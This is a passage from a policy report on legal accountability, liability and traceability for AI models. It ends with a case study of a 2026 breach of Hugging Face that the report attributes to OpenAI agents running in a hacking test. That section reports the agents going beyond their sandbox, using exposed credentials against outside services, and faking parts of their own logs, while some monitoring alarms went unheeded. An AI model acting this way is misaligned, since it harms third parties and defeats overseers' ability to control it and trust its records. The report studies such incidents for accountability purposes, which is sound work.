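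Orrick advises developers to close the gap with contracts that require modifiers to report their changes, allow audits of those changes and compensate the developer for any resulting fine. This can work for a customer with an account but is much harder with published weights. An open-source model below the systemic-risk tier could also lose its exemption from some of the Act's duties if its developer adds extra conditions.

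Product safety law offers another test, which CERRE examines for high-risk systems. Roughly, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk beyond what the product's original risk assessment covered, and so requires new protective measures. If lawmakers applied this test to models, anyone who removed the safeguards would become accountable, however little computation it took. But a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to use as a baseline, and thousands of small firms would have to judge whether their changes had raised a risk. A compromise would keep the computation threshold for ordinary changes and add a short list of changes that always transfer accountability, starting with the removal of safeguards.

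### The derivative rule in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, came closest to making developers fully accountable for their models. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and created new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled "critical harms".

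Under SB 1047, the developer's duties extended to derivatives of its model, including unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. A modifier became a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. For a model just above the bill's size threshold, the European threshold for modifiers would be nearly the same, at 3.3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the European threshold rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would have been too small for SB 1047 to cover.

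The two rules differ most on modifications below the threshold. SB 1047 clearly required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An official would have known which developer to contact about any cheap fine-tune of a covered model. But an open-weight developer would have had to guard against strangers' modifications that it could neither see nor undo. In practice, it could have tested before release how easily others could remove the safeguards, and withheld the weights if removal was too easy. Supporters could reasonably call that the purpose of the rule, and opponents could reasonably call it a restriction on open models. Phillips-Robins and Singer partly attribute the later state bills' emphasis on transparency over liability to the controversy about SB 1047.

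### Merged, distilled, internal and foreign models

The table applies the developer, control and market rules to five difficult cases. It leaves out contracts, because they bind only those who sign.

| Case | Developer rule | Control rule | Market rule, as in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | Original developer | Modifier for its changes, developer for the rest | Modifier if it crosses the line or uses its own name; otherwise probably the developer |
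| Merger of two models | Both original developers | Whoever merged them | Probably whoever merged them, but the test is unclear |
| Model trained on another's outputs | Developer of the new model | Developer of the new model | Developer of the new model |
| Model used only inside its developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, but only if the use affects outsiders in certain ways |
| Foreign developer with no local office | Developer, if anyone can reach it | Developer, deployer or both | Developer, through a local representative; the local seller if the developer excluded that market |

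A modifier can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. If the Commission counted only the averaging, no merger would cross the one-third line. Its guidelines do require developers to include the computation that went into the weights being merged when they assess whether the resulting model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Two models of 6 × 10^24 operations each, both below the tier, would together make one of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The guidelines don't specify whether the same sum applies when deciding who the provider is, or how to count two fine-tuned copies of the same original, whose shared training could be counted twice.

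Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is treated the opposite way. The developer of the new model must count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the model it learned from. A company could therefore distill a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, use 10^24 itself, and stay well below the systemic-risk threshold with a model that has acquired some of the same abilities. The Commission can still decide to place such a model in the systemic-risk tier. If the original developer makes the distilled version itself, the Commission regards it as part of the same model, and the duties carry over. Holding the original developer accountable for a copy that a rival made against its wishes would be harsh, though one might ask whether it took reasonable steps to notice.

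When a model never leaves its developer, only the developer could be held accountable, and it is unclear whether any duty applies. As described earlier, the Commission treats some internal uses as placing the model on the market. Testing is harder to classify. CERRE describes developers who put unreleased models on public comparison sites, show them to a random share of existing users or offer private previews to selected customers. The Act's research exemption covers testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". The Act provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems. General-purpose models seem to have no equivalent, so a preview for a few thousand users may trigger either all of the developer's duties or none.

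Regulators may find it hard to enforce rules against a foreign developer even when it is easy to identify. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established, and Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, which reproduces the Act's text). The EU already uses such representatives in its laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices (Friedl, 2025).

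The representative gives officials someone they can address in addition to the developer or instead of it. A representative that has reason to believe the developer is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The resignation is a useful warning, but it deprives the Office of its local contact just when it needs one. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so a representative with a small office and no assets can satisfy the rule. The EU's medical device law is stricter, because it can make the representative liable for a defective device alongside a foreign manufacturer that has neglected its duties. Lawmakers could copy that provision if they wanted people to be able to sue the representative as well as the developer.

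Open-source developers outside the systemic-risk tier need no representative. A foreign developer can also clearly exclude the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company may then have to document training that the foreign developer carried out, possibly without that developer's help.

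### Holding a named person to account

When only the company is accountable, its shareholders bear the fine, and the person who made the decision may have moved to a competitor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a person's name to every consequential decision about a frontier model, including decisions made long before release, such as which incidents to class as minor. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision.

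They add that such a record achieves little unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty. They also recognize that the idea could backfire, since a surgeon judged only by the number of deaths will refuse the sickest patients. They would therefore have reviewers ask whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, as well as whether the outcome was bad.

Financial regulation offers a precedent for making individual executives accountable. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can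 face up to 20 years in prison.

The threat of prosecution has proved hard to carry out. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He said that subordinates had hidden a huge fraud from him. The Act probably had a greater effect inside companies. Many chief executives began asking managers below them to sign their own certificates, which created a new record of who had signed. *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a research review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, found signs that financial reporting had improved. But the Act also introduced new audits and a new audit regulator, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the signatures.

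Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators approve each senior manager's appointment, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove that the manager lied.

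A case in British banking resembles the AI supply chain. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. A supplier and its subcontractors had done much of the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, still fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the outsourcing. Such cases are rare, and the other evidence is weak. In the regulator's own evaluation in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour, but firms would be expected to give their regulator a favourable answer.

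Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has proposed a National AI Charter Act that would require AI company executives to sign quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Jayapal released the plan on 1 October 2026 as a framework and has not introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear whose executives would have to sign.

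Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an executive who believed a mistaken safety team could argue, as Scrushy did, that they didn't know the statements they certified were false. Accountants also have detailed standards for deciding whether a balance sheet is accurate, while experts don't agree on what makes a frontier model safe. A certificate would be easier to enforce if it covered plain facts, such as that the listed tests took place, that the incident log is complete, and that nobody overrode a written objection without giving reasons. For failures that involve no lie, an AI law would need something closer to the British duty to take reasonable steps, with a named manager responsible for the company's suppliers and for the modifications it permits. Neither approach would hold accountable someone who fine-tunes a published model and uploads it under a pseudonym.

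## Liability for harm and the evidence it needs

Fines go to the state, and imprisoning an executive doesn't compensate the people harmed. To get money from the companies in the gas case, the injured neighbour would have to sue. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, and the Trump administration relies heavily on this effect. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful its developer has to be.

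### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The neighbour would have to prove that a company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury. The case against the software company is fairly simple, because a careful firm would have ensured that any mention of a smell triggered a phone call. The case against the developer is much harder, because the developer never knew about the repair desk and nobody has settled what reasonable care means in training a frontier model.

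Under product-defect liability, the neighbour would have to prove that the product was less safe than the public can rightly expect and that this defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. In practice, the parties often argue about care anyway. Many American states require a claimant who challenges a design to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For a model, that could mean paying experts to show that a differently trained model would have caught the tenant's message without also raising hundreds of false alarms.

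Strict liability here means liability that requires neither carelessness nor a defect. For example, a demolition firm that uses explosives generally has to pay for damage to nearby houses, however careful it was. Lawyers often also use "strict" for product-defect liability, which does require a defect.

| Ground | What the neighbour must prove besides the injury | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
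| Negligence | Duty of care, carelessness, causal link | Test results, internal warnings, decisions about safeguards |
| Product defect | Defect, causal link | Model version, its instructions and output, similar complaints |
| Strict liability | Causal link to the activity that the rule covers | Proof that this developer's model was involved |

American courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product. A mother sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, blaming the service for her 14-year-old son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court let her product liability claim proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

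### When no record identifies the model

Suppose the software company was switching models in the week of the explosion and kept no record of which model handled which message. The tenant's report could have gone to the old model, the new one or a cheaper backup, each from a different supplier. If all three are equally likely, there is a one-third probability that any given supplier's model misfiled the message. An American civil court normally requires a probability above one half. The neighbour would therefore lose against every supplier, even though one of their models must have misfiled the message.

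Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let people harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. But both hunters had been careless, and the manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas two of the three models in the gas case might have handled the message correctly.

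The neighbour could still sue the software company, because its assistant failed, whichever model it contained. That may be enough for one injury. But if the company can't pay, or if the same fault affects a thousand other products, the claim needs to include the model's supplier.

The model's name is not enough either, because the result depends on the version, the software company's instructions and the exact message. A model can answer the same question differently on another day, so rerunning it a year later may prove little. The neighbour also has to show what would have happened if the message had been filed correctly. If no engineer could have arrived before the explosion, the misfiled message did not cause the injury.

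### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes some of this easier to prove. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies first place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification after that date can bring them under the Directive.

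Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The neighbour could sue the software company as the assistant's manufacturer, and possibly the model's supplier as the manufacturer of a defective component. If several companies are liable, the neighbour can claim the full amount from any one of them. Neither a contract nor a national cap can reduce what the companies owe the neighbour.

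The Directive does not mention model weights. It excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so a developer might argue that weights are information too. The argument looks weak when the weights determine how a product behaves, but a court may have to settle it.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. Hugging Face could not use it to claim for July's break-in. A job applicant whom a model discriminated against would also have to claim under another law.

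#### Disclosure and presumptions

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the defendant to compile new documents from information it already has. Under Germany's draft law, the material could include test records and data from monitoring the product in use, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

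The Directive also tells courts when to presume facts that the claimant can't easily prove:

- **Defect:** The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence that it had to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Causal link:** If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
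- **Excessive difficulty:** If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works inside.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The last could help the neighbour most, since a court could accept that the assistant was probably defective without an expert explaining billions of weights. It would help less in choosing among the three suppliers, because a one-third chance hardly makes any of them the likely source.

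The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, so if the software company never logged which model handled each message, it has no such record to disclose. A missing log can lead to a presumption of defect only if another law required the product to be able to record its operation. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force and would probably not cover the repair desk. Until some other law requires logs, a badly advised company might decide that keeping fewer records is safer.

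The cloud host may have the missing record, but it might not be a defendant. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

#### Modified and open-source models

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. If product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk.

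The amount of computation does not matter under this test, so the specialist firm in the gas case could be liable as a manufacturer even though it used far less than the AI Act's threshold for becoming a provider. The firm can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This is harder to prove for a model than for a car with new brakes, because further training can alter every weight. The firm's best evidence would be results from the same tests run before and after its training.

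Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. A developer might use this defence when a model behaves in a way no one expected. But the Directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Member states may also remove the defence for particular types of product.

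The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model free of charge would not be liable under it for harm the model causes, but a company that built the model into a commercial product would be liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption applies to a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, because supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity. Many open-weight models also come with restrictions that may mean they do not count as open source.

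#### National laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many are late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as having finished theirs. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

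If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state. National versions may also differ; Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which should make the presumption easier to obtain.

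The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Businesses with financial losses, and others the product rules don't cover, therefore still depend largely on national liability law.

### Liability bills in Congress

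The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill would also let the government block dangerous models. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy have released the bill as a discussion draft.

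The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be the kind of case the sponsors have in mind, since a model attacked an outsider. The gas case fits less well, because the assistant misfiled a message and took no action against the neighbour. The word "unintended" may also cause disputes. If a user tells a model to steal, the user intended the theft but the developer did not. If the user's intention matters, a court will need to see the user's instructions.

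Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft from October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Like the SAFE AI Act, it focuses on people who never agreed to a developer's terms of service. Those terms often send disputes to private arbitration or limit damages, but they generally can't bind third parties.

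Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that claimants could use circumstantial evidence when defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. For a design defect, they would normally still have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

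The bill defines "developer" broadly enough to include the software company that designed the assistant. The property manager would be a deployer. If it had not modified or misused the assistant, it could ask the court to drop it from the case, provided the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. This protects small customers only if somebody can identify the developer.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, took the opposite approach in 2025. Her bill would have protected developers from some claims over tools used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals if the developers published key design specifications and a model card (a summary of what a model does and how well), according to PYMNTS. These documents would have provided more information about the model, but they wouldn't have recorded its output to a particular doctor about a patient.

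### Should frontier developers be strictly liable?

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has drafted a state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also cancel contracts that make other companies reimburse the developer, and give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue.

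The main argument for strict liability is that developers know far more than courts about what they could have done differently. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable precautions pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it has little financial reason to delay a release or look for better precautions that no court would expect. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm too. Outsiders can do little to protect themselves from the harm and receive no share of the developer's profit.

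The main objection is that other people may be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. Someone who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it in an attack has made choices that the developer can't reverse. Developers also receive only part of the benefit their models create, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold models that do more good than harm.

A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute partly answers this objection. It would treat developers as manufacturers unless a third party has substantially altered the model, and would count poor control mechanisms or inadequate testing as signs of a defect. OpenAI has also accepted the general idea of liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI states this as a single principle in its proposal and never defines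 severe risk.

Strict liability is easiest to justify for a served model, which the developer can monitor, change and switch off. If someone modifies published weights, it would make more sense to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the modification and made it harder. In either case, victims need to prove whose model was involved. If terrorists used one of several similar models to plan an attack and then wiped their computers, even strict liability would not help the victims identify which developer to sue.

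### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

If the developer is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year.

A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million in expected damage but save the developer only $5 million. It would lose money for shareholders, even though the public would gain more than twice what it costs.

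The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but many smaller developers and modifiers are worth much less. A rich company could also put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. A company's value before an accident is a poor guide to what it can pay afterwards, because customers and investors may leave as the claims arrive.

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of young users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of that earlier value, though the court still has to approve the sale. The lawsuits may not be the main reason the company failed, but the sale price shows how little may be left for people with claims.

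In a US bankruptcy, people with unpaid injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings. The court can also let a buyer take over the business free of most earlier claims, leaving the claimants to compete for the sale price. An AI service may therefore continue under a new owner while the former owner can't pay the people harmed.

Bankruptcy can also endanger evidence. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When Character.AI announced the auction result, it said that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This exception protects children's privacy, but the excluded chats may be the main evidence in a child's case. Someone has to preserve them securely until the claims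 are over, even if the company that collected them no longer exists.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes too large for the developer to cover. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk before a catastrophe happened. But a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to becoming a catastrophe, which would be difficult.

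### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for part of a remote risk every year. If the developer in the example had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $20 million a year. If the insurer could verify that the new safeguard halved the risk, it could halve the premium. The safeguard would then save the developer $15 million a year instead of $5 million. That is still slightly less than it costs, so the law would have to require more cover.

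No insurer is likely to sell that much. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. They worry more about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, which may not hold when those customers share a model.

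AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have already asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use a standard clause that excludes bodily injury linked to generative AI. If the software company's policy contains that clause, the company that is easiest for the neighbour to sue may have no insurance for the accident. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to help an AI insurance market develop.

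The US Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not cover a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee and limited the industry's total liability. Congress later replaced most of the guarantee with a shared fund, and in 2024 it extended the scheme for another 40 years.

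Each large reactor site now carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large American reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that limit, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. The insurance also covers suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier was at fault. If the regulator classes an accident as extraordinary, operators give up several defences, including the argument that they weren't negligent.

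The scheme has never faced a disaster close to its limit. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the regulator decided that the accident did not meet the legal definition of extraordinary. Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares operators the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. But the shared fund gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. The industry also set up its own body to inspect plants in 1979, though probably more because the accident had damaged every plant's reputation than because of this financial interest.

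A similar fund for frontier AI would have far fewer members. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe almost $17 billion. Some could pay it over several years, but a small developer could not, and a fund that admitted only rich companies would leave out some of the companies most likely to default. Contributions could instead depend on revenue or on how widely customers use a company's models.

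Attribution would be a harder problem. A reactor stays in one place and has a licensed operator, whereas a harmful model may be an altered copy on an unknown person's computer. A fund could pay victims even if nobody identified the model. The EU Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. But if nobody established whose model caused the damage, careful developers would pay the same into the fund as careless ones.

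## What it means to trace a model, and what one incident showed

Tracing a model requires separate records of its identity, custody and actions. The identity record gives the exact version and its lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from. The custody record lists everyone who held the weights or could use the model through an account, with dates. The action record covers what people asked the model, what it answered, and any steps it took itself, such as running a command.

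*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a broader definition that also covers the decisions behind a system's behaviour, including who approved a change and why. Records of those decisions matter for judging a company's conduct, but the three questions come first because their answers identify which company to judge.

### One answer without the others

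Suppose a researcher finds a model file on a public website and shows by testing that it is a retrained copy of a well-known open-weight model. The researcher now knows what the file is, but not who has downloaded it or what they have done with it.

A university that gives forty students a login to its "campus assistant" can tell from its list of accounts who has access. But if the supplier replaces the model every few weeks and nobody logs the chats, the university can't tell which model a student used in March, or what it answered.

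An online shop might find 3,000 attempts to log in to its customers' accounts in one night, with a speed and pattern that suggest an AI agent. The shop can describe the attempts minute by minute without knowing which model was involved or who was running it.

In the gas case, the missing information was the model's identity. A law that simply requires "traceability" could therefore produce a large archive without the records needed to identify the model.

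### Transparency, labelling and surveillance

Transparency means giving the public general information about a model, whereas traceability concerns particular events and can stay confidential. Ojewale and colleagues describe model cards and similar documents as snapshots. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was running that day, what its instructions and settings were, and who had approved them. A model card published a year earlier would not contain this information.

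Content labelling marks a text, image or video as made by AI, and some labels also identify the tool. A label partly answers the identity question if nobody removes it, but it doesn't show who requested the content. Labels are little use for agents, since an action such as deleting a file produces no content to label.

Surveillance is harder to separate from tracing, because the same log can serve both. If a company stored every customer's prompts for ten years and let officials search them at will, tracing would be easy, but officials could also read people's medical questions and business plans. Tracing differs from surveillance in what the log contains, who may search it and on what grounds. Custody records need only names, dates and model versions. For some action records, a company could keep a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Someone who already has a suspicious file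 could then check whether its hash is in the log without reading anyone else's files.

### How to judge a tracing system

*Coverage* is the share of models, users and actions for which usable records exist. It shrinks along a supply chain. If a developer, a host and a software company each have a usable record of 90% of requests, and their gaps are unrelated, a complete trail exists for

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of requests.

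*Accuracy* depends on two kinds of error, missed matches and false matches. Suppose a test for copies of a certain model catches every copy and wrongly flags 1% of other models. In a collection of 100,000 models that includes 100 copies, it flags all 100 copies and 999 other models, so only about one match in eleven is correct. Investigators could use such a test to decide where to look, but nobody should fine a company based on its results.

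*Retention time* limits how far back anyone can look. If the host keeps its logs for two years and the software company keeps its logs for 30 days, an investigator who arrives two months after an incident will find only the host's logs of it.

*Resistance to tampering* means that no one can alter or delete records undetected. Ojewale and colleagues want time-stamped entries in sequence, in a store that allows additions but no changes. This is harder to ensure with agents, because the model under investigation may itself be able to write to the log.

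*Speed* is the time from question to answer. A court can use an answer that takes a year, but a company under attack can't.

The last measure is *who may query* the records. If only the developer can search them, everyone else depends on its goodwill. Wider access and longer retention make tracing easier, but they also increase the damage if the records leak.

### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July 2026 the model platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company could reconstruct what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events. It used AI to analyse the log in hours instead of days, after switching to an open-weight model because commercial ones refused to process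 attack material. But it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether that model was open-weight or served by a provider.

OpenAI had the missing information but did not realise it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff connected the activity to an internal test of models' hacking skills and saw no link to Hugging Face.

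According to OpenAI's August technical report, the link emerged on 20 July, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in somebody's account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced in its own response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account during its investigation, along with the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to its models on 21 July.

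Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the intrusion. The two companies spent very little of that time comparing evidence. They had a probable answer within a day of discussing the credentials.

Their first public accounts still didn't match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that they described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI had not stated what data its agents had accessed or for how long. Hugging Face later put together a fuller timeline by matching its own logs with logs that the agents had left on a third party's computer. It had retrieved those logs while fighting off the intrusion. The timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging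 Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, counting only those that Hugging Face could recover. According to the timeline, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

| Who held the records | What they contained | What they helped to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform logs, list of affected credentials | What the agents did on its systems |
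| A customer of the cloud company Modal | Agents' logs on a computer they had used as a base | What the agents did from there |
| A user of another, unnamed service | Files the agents had stored, including credentials | Whether the two investigations concerned the same attack |
| OpenAI | Model versions, test runs, agents' transcripts | Which models took part, who was running them and what each agent did |

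Only OpenAI could establish that two models had taken part. Most of the activity came from a research prototype used by a small number of OpenAI staff, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. Identifying the model is only part of tracing an incident, because one model can run as many agents at once. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI behaviour, examined the incident at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Working out what each agent did required the agents' individual transcripts.

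### Other affected accounts and the earlier activity

On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly, but did not name them.

The public learned of one victim from someone other than OpenAI. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the same day that the agents had used a customer's computing environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). He stressed that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was intact. There can be good reasons not to name a victim. But if only the service is told, the person whose account the agents used depends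 on it to pass on the message.

OpenAI's August report also traced related behaviour back to May. On 13 May one of its agents used a Hugging Face user's access token that was already exposed online. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform, though OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach. Around that time one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the hacking test but decided to let the test continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

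The May findings show why it matters how long logs are kept. If OpenAI had kept logs for only 30 days, its investigators on 20 July could have looked back only to 20 June. They would have found the June alarm but nothing from May, whereas 90 days of logs would have covered both.

An investigator would also have to distrust some of the records, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This makes a second set of records at another company more valuable, since the investigator could check one set against the other.

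OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders saw its records. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, which is unusually generous access. But their review covered only 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its investigation. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed and the review did not cover. METR calls for outsiders to examine the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

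### What outsiders could have found out alone

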